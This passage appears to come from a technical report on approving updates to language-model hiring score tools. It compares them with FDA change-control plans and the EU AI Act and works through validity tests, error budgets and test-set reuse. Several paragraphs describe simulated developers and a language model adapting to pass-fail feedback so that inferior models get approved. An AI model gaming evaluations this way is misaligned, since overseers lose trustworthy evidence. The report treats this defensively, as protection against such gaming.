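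*Beyond P-Values* (2026) objects that the FDA has not specified how to quantify safety and effectiveness over time, and proposes continuing limits on measures such as worst-case risk. It cites earlier FDA documents, but the 2024 text also lets the manufacturer set the pass marks. The FDA would presumably reply that a change suitable for one device may be unsuitable for another, and that its staff examine each plan. That is reasonable, but Fibresolve's margin suggests that examination does not always produce a strict standard, and the reply does not help an employer whose plan nobody examines.

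*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the FDA as the most accountable of the regulators it compares, but considers the agency's review before sale stronger than its monitoring afterwards. It expects this gap to matter more as devices become more adaptive. However, the FDA does ask for surveillance plans as part of the update procedures, and Baumhardt reads the final wording as more formal than the draft. The FDA can also require monitoring, as it did with the study of Fibresolve on modern images.

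A newer worry is that manufacturers will use one language model to judge another. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA has set no validation thresholds for such judges, and proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update that a model helped to select. It says the FDA's 2026 discussion paper partly addresses this by extending its expectation of independent judges to language models. A hiring vendor could easily use a second model to check whether the new scores look sensible, but that check would not show whether the scores predict job performance.

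Manufacturers and doctors have the opposite complaint. Baumhardt regrets that a company cannot introduce a plan through the Special 510(k), a route for changes to its own device. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, argues that without well-designed plans, regulation would delay improvements that benefit patients. Almarie and colleagues think the low uptake of plans reflects uncertainty about how to run them.

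### The European rule

The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains that the United States leaves such rules to an agency for each sector, while the EU put its rules for high-risk systems into one law. That law covers hiring because its high-risk list includes software that filters or ranks job applicants.

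The company that develops such a system, the provider, must check it against the Act's requirements (a "conformity assessment") before selling it. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes are not substantial under Article 43(4) if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation.

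Monthly retraining fits this exemption fairly well. Switching to a new base model is harder to describe as continuing to learn, so a vendor would have to rely on the definition in Article 3(23) and show that it had planned the switch. A sentence reserving the right to change models should not be enough, because the first assessment could not have examined anything so vague. Under Article 25, an employer that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties, so an administrator who rewrites the prompt without a plan could leave the employer with those duties.

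Providers of hiring systems carry out the assessment without any outside body. They therefore approve their own lists of future changes, which is much weaker protection than the FDA's review.

These rules were originally due to apply to hiring systems on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest. A vendor or employer should check the date in the current text of the Act.

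### A plan for the call-center employer

The employer's plan could fit on one page:

| Heading | Terms |
|---|---|
| Use | The score ranks applicants for customer-support jobs, and the top 20% get an interview. The January version is the reference version. |
| Permitted changes | Rewording the prompt; changing the sampling settings or the parser; moving to another base model with a dated identifier; retraining or fine-tuning on people outside the archive set. No more than one release a month. |
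| Changes that need a new plan | Scoring for another job; adding a question or data source; moving the cutoff; letting the score decide who is hired. |
| Forbidden changes | Training on the archive set; using a model name that switches automatically to the provider's latest release. |
| Data | The 400 people in the archive set. The vendor sees their applications but never their ratings. Hires from the interview lottery join the set when their ratings arrive. |
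| Tests | Score the archive set with the new version. Compare its correlation with ratings against those of the January version and the current version, for the same people. |
| Margins | Release the version only if, with 95% confidence, its correlation is no more than 0.05 below that of either version. Reject it if more than half the applications get the same score. If any group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's, a lawyer reviews the version before release. |
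| Sign-off | The vendor certifies the version log. A psychologist who works for neither the vendor nor the recruiting team runs the tests. The head of human resources approves the release but cannot waive a margin. |
| Release | Switch only between hiring rounds. Tell recruiters what has changed. |
| Failure | Keep the current version and record the result. Test the same version again only after finding and documenting a fault in the data or software. |
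| Rollback | The vendor keeps the previous version available for 90 days. If the weekly rescoring shows an unexplained change, restore the previous version and rescore everyone in the open round. If no approved version is available, draw the interviewees at random. |
| Amendments | Date and sign a new edition before anyone tests a version under it. |

The margin of 0.05 is a business decision. If the correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.20, applicants in the top fifth would perform about 0.28 standard deviations above the mean instead of 0.35. Another employer might accept a larger or smaller loss, but a smaller margin would need a larger archive set. The employer should be able to justify its margin by what the lost performance would cost, which is a better basis than the width of the interval from its first study.

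The employer could also use stored data to test a new cutoff, but the plan doesn't cover cutoffs because its margins apply to the whole ranking. Testing a cutoff requires a separate pass mark, and the employer changes the cutoff rarely enough to write a new edition each time.

Managers will probably object most to the random draw. The plan includes it because a vendor cannot restore a hosted model that the provider has retired. During the draw, the employer would lose the 0.35 standard deviations it gains from the score, but everyone it hired that way would join the archive set as people chosen without the score. Asking recruiters to read the applications instead would replace the score with another selection procedure, one for which the employer has no study.

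The change plan requires the vendor's agreement. The contract has to give the employer each new version about two weeks before release and the right to stay on the old one. A vendor that runs a single version for all its customers may refuse to keep the old one running. The employer's only option when an update fails would then be to stop using the score, and it should know that before it signs.

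### Where hiring differs from medicine

The largest difference is that nobody reviews an employer's plan before it takes effect. An authorized plan legally allows a device manufacturer to skip an application. An employer has no application to skip, and its plan gives it no immunity, so a court could still find that a version was not job related even though it passed every test. The plan can only supply better evidence, by showing that the employer chose its standard before seeing the result. In *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court was wary of studies that an interested party runs during litigation, which suggests that a court would give this timing some weight.

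A plan can also hurt an employer that doesn't follow it. If the employer releases a version that failed, the applicants' lawyers will have a signed document that says it should not have. This is a good reason to keep the plan short and realistic. An outside psychologist can do part of what the FDA does by criticizing the plan before the first update, but can't stop a release.

Another difference is that the company that changes a medical device also wrote the plan and answers to the FDA. In hiring, the vendor or its model provider usually makes the change, but the employer has to defend it.

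Surgeons had taken tissue from 94.7% of the Fibresolve patients, so when the two versions disagreed about a patient, the diagnosis was good evidence of which was right. A supervisor's rating is noisier and is rarely good enough evidence to decide. If two versions' scores correlate at 0.9, about 20 of the 80 archive-set members in the top fifth would drop out under the new version and 20 others would replace them. The difference between the average ratings of two groups that small has a margin of error of about 0.62 standard deviations, which is more than the whole advantage of the top fifth. The plan therefore compares correlations across all 400 people instead of the ratings of those who change places.

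The Fibresolve patients waited a median of 213 days between their first assessment and the final diagnosis, slightly longer than the employer waits for its six-month ratings. Storing old cases with known outcomes solves the problem of delay in both fields. But an archive of applications will probably go out of date sooner than an archive of CT scans, because applicants who hear what the software looks for may rewrite their applications to suit it, and patients cannot change their scans in this way.

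Missing outcomes are a problem in medicine too, for instance when doctors biopsy only the patients a test has flagged. Imvaria avoided this because all 300 patients already had a diagnosis that didn't depend on the software. The employer can only partly do the same, because even its archive set has no ratings for people who failed the interview or declined the job. It also won't find out that a rejected applicant would have done well, whereas a patient whose disease was missed may come back with worse symptoms.

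Despite these differences, an employer can adopt the parts of the FDA's scheme that depend only on a written commitment. It can list its permitted changes, keep its test data from the vendor, set margins in advance, compare each version with the original as well as the latest, and refuse to release one that fails. It can also adopt the condition in section 515C that the first version must be good enough without any updates. It should not adopt automatic updates. The FDA is willing to consider them for medical devices, but it examines the limits on them first. In hiring, the sign-off is the only time anyone outside the vendor looks at a new version before it scores applicants.

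## Testing one update against the version it replaces

A high correlation between new and old scores is worth knowing, but it isn't enough to show that the old validation study still applies. A vendor that moves to a new base model may nevertheless make that claim to its customers, citing a correlation of 0.90. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), from ETS, the nonprofit behind the GRE admissions test, warns against the same inference. Reading and math scores often correlate highly, although they measure different skills.

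### How much validity agreement can guarantee

Let r1 be the old version's correlation with job performance, r2 the new version's, and r12 the correlation between the two versions' scores. If scores and ratings all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the new scores and the ratings can each be split into a part that the old scores predict and a remainder:

new score = r12 × old score + √(1 − r12²) × a

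rating = r1 × old score + √(1 − r1²) × b

The remainders a and b are uncorrelated with the old scores. Multiplying the two lines together and averaging over all applicants gives

r2 = r1r12 + p√((1 − r1²)(1 − r12²)),

where p is the correlation between a and b. It measures whether the new version's departures from the old scores pick up anything about performance that the old scores missed. Because p must lie between −1 and 1, r2 must lie within r1r12 ± √((1 − r1²)(1 − r12²)). *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) gets the same formula from geometry, by treating each correlation as the cosine of an angle.

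For the call-center employer, r1 is 0.25. With r12 at 0.90, the new validity can be anywhere from −0.20 to 0.65 (0.225 ± 0.422), the range given earlier. Agreement alone guarantees a positive validity only when r1² + r12² is greater than 1, which here requires an r12 above 0.968. To guarantee that the new version loses no more than 0.05 in validity, r12 would have to be at least 0.9987. Even two runs of the same model can fall short of that, as in the résumé test by Ul Haq and colleagues, where GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with itself at 0.987.

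Good Morning America describes a real case, from a 2001 article by Langford, Schwertman and Owens, in which two positive correlations did not imply a third. Among New York Yankees batters, those with more triples tended to have more base hits, and those with more base hits tended to have more home runs, but triples and home runs were negatively correlated.

Still, the bound is too pessimistic to guide a decision. The new validity would fall to −0.20 only if the changes in scores had a perfect negative correlation with everything about performance that the old scores missed. A whole scoring tool correlates only 0.25 with ratings, so this correlation, p, is more realistically between −0.1 and 0.1. That puts the new validity between about 0.18 and 0.27. The employer's plan allows a fall to 0.20, so this range includes both versions the employer should release and versions it should reject.

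The vendor's shortcut is reasonable when both versions respond to the same qualities in an application and differ only in random noise. There are then three possibilities for versions that correlate at 0.90:

- If the new version is the old one with extra noise, its validity is 0.25 × 0.90, or about 0.23.
- If both versions are equally noisy, their validities are equal.
- If the new version removes noise that the old one had, its validity is 0.25 / 0.90, or about 0.28.

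The employer can partly check this assumption by running each version twice. Dividing r12 by the square root of the product of the two run-to-run correlations estimates how well the versions would agree without noise. If each version correlates with itself at 0.90, the highest possible correlation between them is also 0.90, which gives an estimate of 1. Guo's correlations for two Claude Opus versions, 0.73 between versions and 0.87 and 0.94 between runs, give an estimate of 0.81, so those versions were responding partly to different things.

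The assumption should therefore hold for a corrected typo or for the same weights on new servers, but it needs testing for a new base model. *When is correlation transitive* defends the shortcut more broadly by showing that positive correlations tend to carry over on average when the variables are "generic", meaning, roughly, that they point in random directions. But a vendor doesn't choose its updates at random. A new model that favors polished prose, for example, will depart from the old scores in one particular direction.

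### Who would lose an interview

By the earlier calculation for normally distributed scores, an update whose scores correlate at 0.90 with the old version's replaces about a quarter of the people in the top fifth. Over a year, about 600 of the employer's 2,400 interviewees would lose their places to others. Even at a correlation of 0.99, about 190 would lose theirs.

Most of these people are near the cutoff. Of the 600, about 500 ranked in the top fifth but below the top tenth under the old version, and about 100 ranked in the top tenth. The calculation assumes that the versions agree equally well at every level, which may be wrong. Aggarwal and colleagues found closer agreement on strong statements than on weak ones, and describe GPT-4o as more lenient or inconsistent with the weak ones. The employer should count the changes at its own cutoff instead of relying on the formula.

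Turnover on this scale is not evidence that the new version is worse. If both versions have a validity of 0.25, the 600 newcomers will perform as well on average as the people they replace. The employer loses nothing, but 600 applicants who would have been selected under the old version are rejected, even though the new version is no more accurate.

### Comparing both versions on the archive set

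The direct test is to score the archive set with both versions and compare how well each set of scores predicts the ratings. Because the employer wants to know whether the new version is worse by more than a tolerable amount, it needs a non-inferiority test. The calculation has four steps:

1. Score every application in the archive set with the new version, and use the old version's stored scores or rescore with it.
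2. Correlate each set of scores with the same ratings.
3. Calculate the difference, r2 − r1, and its standard error.
4. Subtract 1.645 standard errors from the difference. Release the new version only if the result is above −0.05.

The standard error is the square root of the variance of the difference. For n people, the variance is approximately

[(1 − r1²)² + (1 − r2²)² − 2c] / n,

where c = r12(1 − r1² − r2²) − ½r1r2(1 − r1² − r2² − r12²).

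The term c accounts for both correlations coming from the same people and ratings. If some of the 400 people's ratings happen to raise the old version's correlation, they will usually raise the new version's too, so most of the chance error cancels out of the difference. With both validities at 0.25 and r12 at 0.90, the numerator is 0.187, compared with 1.758 for two separate samples.

The number of people needed for an 80% chance of passing a version that is exactly as good as the old one is

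n ≈ ((1.645 + 0.84) / 0.05)² × 0.187 ≈ 460.

The table shows how this changes with the agreement between versions. The validity is 0.25 and the margin 0.05 throughout.

| Correlation between versions | Interviewees replaced, of 2,400 | People needed for 80% power | Power with 400 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 420 | 230 | 95% |
| 0.90 | 600 | 460 | 75% |
| 0.73 | 990 | 1,240 | 41% |
| 0.60 | 1,210 | 1,830 | 31% |
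| Separate samples | – | 4,350 for each version | 19%, with 400 for each version |

The archive set of 400 is therefore just adequate for testing an update that changes the scores modestly, though a new version as good as the old one would still fail one time in four. With a base model that ranks people very differently, most good versions would fail. The employer can then keep the old version or wait until the set has grown.

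The February version described earlier had a correlation of 0.21 in the archive set, against 0.25 for the January version. If the two versions correlate at 0.90, the standard error is about 0.022, and the lower limit of the difference is −0.04 − 1.645 × 0.022, or about −0.076. The true loss could plausibly be larger than 0.05, so the employer keeps the January version. To pass, the February version would have needed a correlation of at least about 0.236.

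An ordinary significance test would have given a more reassuring result. *Calculation for the Test of the Difference* (2013), a free online calculator, tests whether two such correlations are equal. For 0.25 and 0.21, the two-sided p-value is about 0.07, which somebody would report as "no significant difference". But a small sample can easily fail to show a difference, so if updates passed on that result, a vendor with less data would be more likely to have its update pass.

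*Equivalence tests for comparing correlation and regression coefficients* (Counsell and Cribbie, 2015) proposes tests that reverse the usual burden of proof by requiring evidence that two correlations differ by less than a set margin in either direction. An employer has no reason to reject an improvement, so it needs only the side of the test that rules out a decline larger than the margin. Software listed by the R Project runs the two-sided version for correlations that share a variable, with a choice of a default method or a more conservative one. The change plan should name the method, because a borderline update could pass under one and fail under the other.

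The variance formula assumes roughly normal data, but language models often give many applicants the same round score. A bootstrap avoids this assumption. The analyst randomly draws 400 people from the archive set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates both correlations, repeating the process several thousand times. Lottery hires keep their weights in every draw. The new version passes if its correlation is more than 0.05 below the old version's in fewer than 5% of the draws.

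If the employer has scored each application five times, it should average the five correlations rather than the five scores. Averaging the scores removes noise that real applicants will still face, since the tool scores each of them once. It also makes a noisy new version look better than it is.

The test covers only the difference between two versions. The January version's true validity could be as low as 0.16, the bottom of the interval from its own study. If it is, a drop of 0.05 in the new version would remove nearly a third of that validity.

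### Choosing the margin

An employer that bases its margin on the cost of lost performance has to estimate that loss in dollars. A drop of 0.05 in the correlation lowers the average performance of people in the top fifth by 0.07 standard deviations. Suppose an agent whose work is one standard deviation better is worth $10,000 a year more to the employer. If the interview doesn't reduce the loss, it comes to about $420,000 a year across 600 hires. The employer can compare this with the drawbacks of keeping the old version, such as a higher price or the risk that the provider retires its model. The $10,000 is a guess, but it is easier to debate than a correlation.

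The size of the archive set also limits the choice of margin. With 400 people and versions that correlate at 0.90, the smallest margin that gives 80% power is about 0.054. A margin of 0.03 would need about 1,280 people, and with 400 the test would reject an equally good version 60% of the time. An employer should still base the margin on the loss it can tolerate rather than widen it to suit the sample. If it can't tolerate a loss of 0.05, it needs more people or fewer updates.

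The margin should not come from the results of the comparison either, because one can always find some margin that a finished test has met. Zhang and Yang report the smallest effects their data can rule out, but they call these "exclusion bounds" and do not claim equivalence, because they did not choose the values beforehand.

Whoever sets the margin should also decide what happens to a slightly worse version. If the new version's true validity is 0.225, half a margin below the old one's, it passes only about 31% of the time with 400 people. An employer willing to accept such a version needs about 1,850 people to have an 80% chance of passing it.

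ETS has all parties agree on thresholds before an evaluation, and it asks for stricter ones where the stakes are higher. But it treats the thresholds as part of a wider judgment, so they don't decide the matter alone. That suits an organization with its own measurement specialists, human ratings of the same essays and years of experience with an engine. An employer whose vendor is pressing for a release has little other evidence to weigh, so a fixed rule is safer.

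### Testing without an archive set

Many employers will have no archive set, because they relied on the vendor's study when buying a tool, or kept only the scores. The alternatives are all worse, and the ones that measure job performance are slow.

In shadow scoring, both versions score every live applicant, but the employer uses only the old version's scores to select people. With 1,000 applicants a month, the employer can soon estimate precisely how well the versions agree. A correlation of 0.90 would have a 95% interval of about 0.89 to 0.91. The employer can also check how many people would change places, whether scores bunch together and whether the new version fails on some file formats. Job performance ratings arrive much later, and only for people the old version selected, which biases the comparison in favor of the new version.

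To reduce that bias, the employer can interview everyone in the top fifth under either version. At a correlation of 0.90, the two monthly top fifths share about 150 people, and each includes about 50 others. Interviewing all 250 people takes 50 more interviews than using one version alone. If the new version's validity is 0.05 lower, the entire loss of 0.07 standard deviations comes from the quarter of places that the two versions fill with different people. Those chosen only by the old version would therefore outperform those chosen only by the new one by 0.07 / 0.25, or 0.28 standard deviations.

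Ruling out a gap of that size takes about 158 hires from each group. If the employer still hires 50 people a month, about 10 will come from each group, so hiring enough people takes 16 months, and collecting the last ratings takes another six. The employer can't delay a monthly update that long, but it might be able to delay a planned move to a base model that it intends to keep for several years.

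A staged release uses the new version for a few hiring rounds before the rest. The employer should choose those rounds at random and score everyone in a round with the same version. A staged release limits the damage from an obvious failure, such as a parser that reads every score as zero, but it is a poor test of validity because each version selects different people. Detecting a loss of 0.07 standard deviations in the hires' average ratings would take about 2,500 hires per version, or more than eight years of hiring.

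Expert review of disagreements is much faster. The employer could pair 50 applicants chosen only by the old version with 50 chosen only by the new one, hide the scores, and ask experienced supervisors which applicant in each pair is better qualified. If the supervisors had no overall preference for either version's choices, the old version's choice would win 32 or more pairs only about 3% of the time. The supervisors would be judging applications rather than job performance, and they may share the old version's biases. However, they can also explain what changed. For example, they might notice that the new version's choices all have long cover letters, which the employer could not learn from a correlation.

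Texas already uses disagreement and doubt to decide which school test answers people should score. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that the state's scoring engine sends answers to human scorers when its confidence is low. The engine performed badly on those answers, which suggests that it was referring the right ones. An employer could do the same during a transition by having a person read every application on which the two versions disagree about whether to offer an interview. That reader then becomes part of the selection procedure, so the arrangement works better as a temporary measure than as a permanent one.

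### How testing programs replace a scoring engine

Testing organizations have been replacing automated scorers for more than two decades. ETS has used its essay scorer, e-rater, since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater v.2.0* (Attali & Burstein, 2005) compares that version with its predecessor, v.1.3, after ETS had changed which features of writing e-rater measured and how it combined them. The paper also presents separate evidence on the new version's reliability and validity, so the case for v.2.0 does not depend on its similarity to v.1.3.

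Under ETS's current practice, evaluators take essays that the developers did not use for training and score them with both the existing engine and the proposed one. They compare the two score distributions and how closely each engine predicts human ratings. They prefer to measure prediction by the proportional reduction in mean squared error, which is 0 for an engine that predicts no better than giving every essay the average score, and 1 for an engine that perfectly predicts the average rating an essay would get from very many human raters. ETS treats 0.70 as a rough minimum and 0.95 as good enough to use the engine interchangeably with a person. Evaluators also feed in blank, off-topic and foreign-language essays to check that the engine still flags them.

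ETS illustrates the process with invented figures. A proposed engine adds one feature, argument coherence, to ten existing ones. Its scores correlate with human ratings at 0.78, compared with 0.72 for the current engine, and its error reduction is 0.76, compared with 0.66. ETS concludes that the better prediction supports the upgrade, and suggests that 0.75 could have served as the threshold. The two engines' scores correlate at 0.992.

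Putting these figures into the formula for r2 gives a p of 0.75. The tiny part of the new scores that differs from the old ones would have to correlate at 0.75 with everything in the human ratings that the old engine missed. Such a correlation is possible but very rare. An employer that sees such a gain in a vendor's report should ask whether the vendor trained the new model on the test data.

ETS can also limit how much depends on the engine. In the GRE's check-score design, a person rates the essay, e-rater only checks that rating, and another person rates the essay if the two disagree by a lot. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) deliberately biased the engine to imitate training on less able test takers. Between 5% and 8% more essays needed another rating, yet the final writing scores agreed better with all-human scoring, presumably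 because more people had read the essays. A flawed update in this design mostly costs ETS money, whereas in the call-center employer's design it causes applicants to lose interviews.

The larger difference is in the outcome measure. Human ratings of an essay are available within days, and scoring engines predict them well. If both engines correlated at 0.75 with human ratings and at 0.95 with each other, about 105 essays would be enough for a margin of 0.05. The employer would need 230 people and waits six months for each person's rating.

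### What happens when language models replace each other

Language models that score text are newer, and evidence about replacing them comes mostly from research, not operating programs. For the five version changes described earlier, Sunkavalli also tested whether the new version's agreement with human scores on the Portuguese essays, measured by weighted kappa, stayed within 0.02 of the old version's. Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones and falls if a model becomes too strict or too lenient. None of the five changes passed. The table adds results for the employer's question, whether the new version is worse by more than 0.05.

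| Version change | Correlation with human scores | 90% interval for the change in kappa | Worse by no more than 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | 0.51 to 0.51 | +0.025 to +0.059 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 0.51 to 0.53 | −0.128 to −0.090 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 0.55 to 0.56 | −0.021 to −0.001 | Yes |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | 0.47 to 0.50 | +0.122 to +0.172 | Yes |
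| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 to 0.53 | −0.013 to +0.030 | Yes |

Four of the five pass, and two of those had failed the equivalence test because they improved. The exception, Sonnet 4.6, gave much lower scores than Sonnet 4.5 but ranked the essays slightly better. An employer with a fixed passing score should reject or recalibrate it, while one that interviews the top fifth of applicants might reasonably use it. The measure in a change plan therefore has to match the decision the scores support.

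Encouragingly, no correlation fell in these five changes, but this isn't a general rule. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) cites earlier work on four language models in which correlations with human scores declined between two dates, and suggests that model updates can undermine consistency.

Higher average accuracy can also hide new mistakes. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document answers a search query. In every model family, even when overall accuracy rose, the new version got a substantial number of cases wrong that the old version had got right. For nearly all families, one of two standard prompts produced far more of these regressions than the other. Returning to the older model after a successful upgrade could cause even more regressions than the upgrade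 had. An employer that rolls back an update should therefore expect another round of changes in who gets an interview, even though the older version has better evidence behind it.

Some apparent losses come from formatting. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) reports that one commercial model's replacement scored 3.9 percentage points lower on an instruction-following test when the scoring required exact compliance, but only 0.04 points lower under more lenient scoring. Before rejecting a new model, an employer should read some of the raw replies and check that its parser is extracting the right number. If the parser is at fault, the model with the repaired parser is a new version, and the employer has a documented reason to test again.

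A small test on chosen examples can overstate or understate the effect of an update. Zhang and Yang audited each new model on 48 research proposals, half of them picked or constructed to be clearly sound or clearly flawed. Google's Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on these examples but by only 0.11 on ordinary proposals. Scores from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 fell on opposite sides of the cutoff for 12.5% of the examples but 33% of the ordinary proposals. Recalibrating the scores reduced the 33% to 19% but could not change which proposals ranked at the top. A vendor's audit of a few dozen chosen applications is therefore a sensible way to catch a broken model before the employer spends time on the archive set, but its results should not go into the release decision.

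## Approving a long series of updates

The non-inferiority test limits the risk of a single release, but the call-center employer's vendor wants to issue twelve a year. Even if the employer tests each one properly, the procedure can get steadily worse as small losses add up. The chance of having approved at least one bad version also grows with each release. The archive set also becomes less reliable the more often the employer reuses it.

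### Small losses that add up

Suppose the employer compares each version only with its predecessor and allows the correlation with job performance to fall by up to 0.05. Five updates that each lose the full 0.05 would all be within the margin, but together they would reduce the correlation from 0.25 to 0.

That exact sequence is unlikely, because a version that has lost the full 0.05 passes the test only 5% of the time. Smaller losses are more dangerous. With 400 people and successive versions that correlate at 0.90, a version passes if its observed correlation is no more than about 0.014 below the previous version's. Twelve updates that each lost 0.014 would lower the observed correlation from 0.25 to about 0.08 without failing a test.

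Drug researchers use the term bio-creep for what happens when a slightly worse drug passes a non-inferiority trial and becomes the standard for the next trial, so that the drug after it has a weaker standard to meet. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process in diagnostic software. They measured accuracy by the share of ill patients the software found and the share of healthy patients it cleared. Their simulated manufacturer proposed a long series of updates, each of which lowered one share a little and raised the other by half as much. Under a policy that compared each update only with the latest approved version, both shares fell from about 0.79 to 0.72 over about nine approvals.

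Comparing every update only with the first version has the opposite weakness. In another of their simulations, the first version scored 0.70 on both measures, and the proposed updates improved for a while and then alternately worsened and improved. Almost every update beat the first version, so this policy approved more than 40 versions and ended at 0.75. A policy that compared each update with every version approved so far ended at 0.80.

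The employer's change plan already requires comparing each new version with both the January version and the current one. The January comparison limits the total loss, however many updates there are. It needs only the January version's stored scores for the archive set, so the employer can still make it after the provider retires the model. The comparison also gets stricter as a new version's scores correlate less with the January version's. At a correlation of 0.73, the new version must do slightly better than the January version on the archive set to pass.

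Even with these two comparisons, if the April version truly reached 0.30, later versions could slip back to 0.20 in small steps. The employer can prevent this by making the April version a second fixed reference, but only after a test has shown that it is better than the January version. Having the highest observed correlation so far isn't enough to show this, because the highest of several results is partly luck.

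Each extra comparison also makes a good version less likely to pass. A version as good as both January's and the current one has about a 75% chance of passing if there is one comparison, and about 65% if there are two.

### Wrong approvals that add up

A test at the 5% level has a one-in-twenty chance of approving a version that has lost exactly 0.05. If twelve such versions are tested independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If only three of the twelve versions are this bad, the chance that at least one of those three passes is 14%.

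The employer's tests are not independent, because they all use the same people and the same January scores. If the scores from the twelve bad versions correlate at 0.90 with the January scores and with one another, the chance that at least one bad version passes falls to about 27%, but the errors tend to occur together. If the January version happened to look worse in the archive set than it is, every later comparison with it is too easy to pass, and several bad versions may pass.

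The usual remedy is an error budget, in which the employer decides what risk it will accept for the whole series, say 5%, and gives each test a share. With twelve equal shares, each test runs at about the 0.42% level. The chance that any bad version passes is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

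Feng, Emerson and Simon used a policy that allowed an average of at most 0.2 wrong approvals in any 15 consecutive rounds. Each test used part of this allowance, which became available again once the test was more than 15 rounds old. Without such a window, tests would gradually use up the allowance and leave almost nothing for new ones. The limit slowed down good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, average accuracy over the run was about 0.75, compared with 0.77 for the policy that checked only the latest version. Feng, Emerson and Simon acknowledge that their policies cannot control errors indefinitely without a large loss of performance. As one possible solution, they suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

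Their guarantee also requires the patient data to come from one unchanging distribution over the entire period, as *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out.

### How reuse wears out an archive set

A statistical test assumes that nobody used the test data to choose the version being tested. That is true of the first update. But if the vendor learns that the February version failed and designs the March version in response, the March version depends slightly on the 400 people in the archive set.

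It might seem that a vendor can't learn much from a pass or a fail. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, tested this with a simulated developer who was trying to exploit the answers. Four of the six authors worked at the FDA. The developer started with the best possible model, so that every change made it worse, and had 50 attempts on a test set of 100 cases. It nudged one irrelevant part of the model up or down, and whenever a change passed, it pushed further in the same direction. Each test ran at the 10% level. The developer got at least one inferior model approved in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the tests indicated that accuracy had risen by at least 0.02, when on average it had fallen by 0.025. (The measure was the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.)

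The employer can bound the damage by counting the pass/fail histories the vendor could have seen. After 11 tests there are 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible histories, and the vendor might design a different twelfth version for each. Over twelve tests there are 2¹² − 1, or 4,095, possible comparisons. If the employer divides its 5% error allowance equally among them, it is protected whatever the vendor does. But it then needs about 1,920 people for an 80% chance of passing an equally good version, compared with 460 for a single test.

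This count also shows why the employer should tell the vendor only whether each version passed or failed. If the employer reported each version's correlation to two decimal places, there might be 20 plausible values each time. Two reports would then allow 400 possible histories of results, compared with four if the employer reported only pass or fail.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to give more informative answers safely. The analyst works freely on a training set and can consult a separate holdout set only through an algorithm:

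1. The analyst asks for an average, such as a model's accuracy.
2. The algorithm calculates it on both sets and checks whether the results differ by more than a threshold, to which it adds random noise.
3. If they don't, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set.
4. If they do, it returns the holdout result with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget of such answers.

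With a large enough holdout set, this permits an enormous number of questions, but it isn't practical for the employer. For twelve questions, a budget of one, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the paper's main theorem gives a holdout set of about 4.2 million people. That is a worst-case guarantee, and it concerns averages instead of correlations, so a much smaller set might do in practice, but the employer has only 400 people.

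The other method that Dwork and colleagues describe is closer to the employer's situation. It gives only yes/no answers and stops after giving one of those answers a set number of times. If the employer retired its archive set after the second approval, only 12 different histories could precede the twelfth test, because at most one of the previous 11 versions could have passed. The number of people needed for twelve tests would fall from 1,920 to about 1,230.

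A vendor can also reduce the problem by committing to a plan in advance. Feng and colleagues ask the developer to specify exactly how it would update the model if it received no feedback. The closer the real updates are to that plan, the smaller the correction, and a developer who follows it exactly has to correct for about 12 comparisons instead of 4,095. They also carry over the unused error allowance from each approved update to later ones. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 tests, dividing the error allowance equally led to two approved updates on average, compared with 5.5 for their best method.

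An employer needs more protection when its vendor tries harder to beat the test. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, all judged on the same evaluation set. With 2,000 test cases, up to 20.7% of the changes approved by policies that kept whatever scored best brought no real improvement. The paper's method, REUSE, returns only the decision and divides its budget over all possible histories. It made no false approvals and improved the classifier about as much as the best of the other policies.

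However, an ordinary test at the 5% level, with no correction, made only four false approvals out of about 190. The language model's task was to improve the classifier, and it had separate development data, whereas the developer in the 2022 simulation was trying to fool the test. A hiring vendor is probably more like the language model, although the vendor does want its updates approved.

### A budget for an unlimited number of updates

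Dividing the error budget equally works only if the employer knows how many updates there will be. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) gives a method that allows any number. The method is for AI systems that analyze data and reach a decision, such as whether a generic drug is equivalent to the original. These systems change whenever somebody edits a prompt or replaces the model. Each version has a false-positive rate, which is how often it reports an effect that isn't there. The aim is never to deploy a version whose rate is too high.

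The method, called continual validation, handles each update as follows:

1. Freeze the new version, including its model, prompts, tools and thresholds.
2. Only then simulate new datasets in which there is no effect to find, under many different conditions.
3. Run the new version and a fixed reference analysis on the same datasets.
4. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the new version's false-positive rate under each condition.
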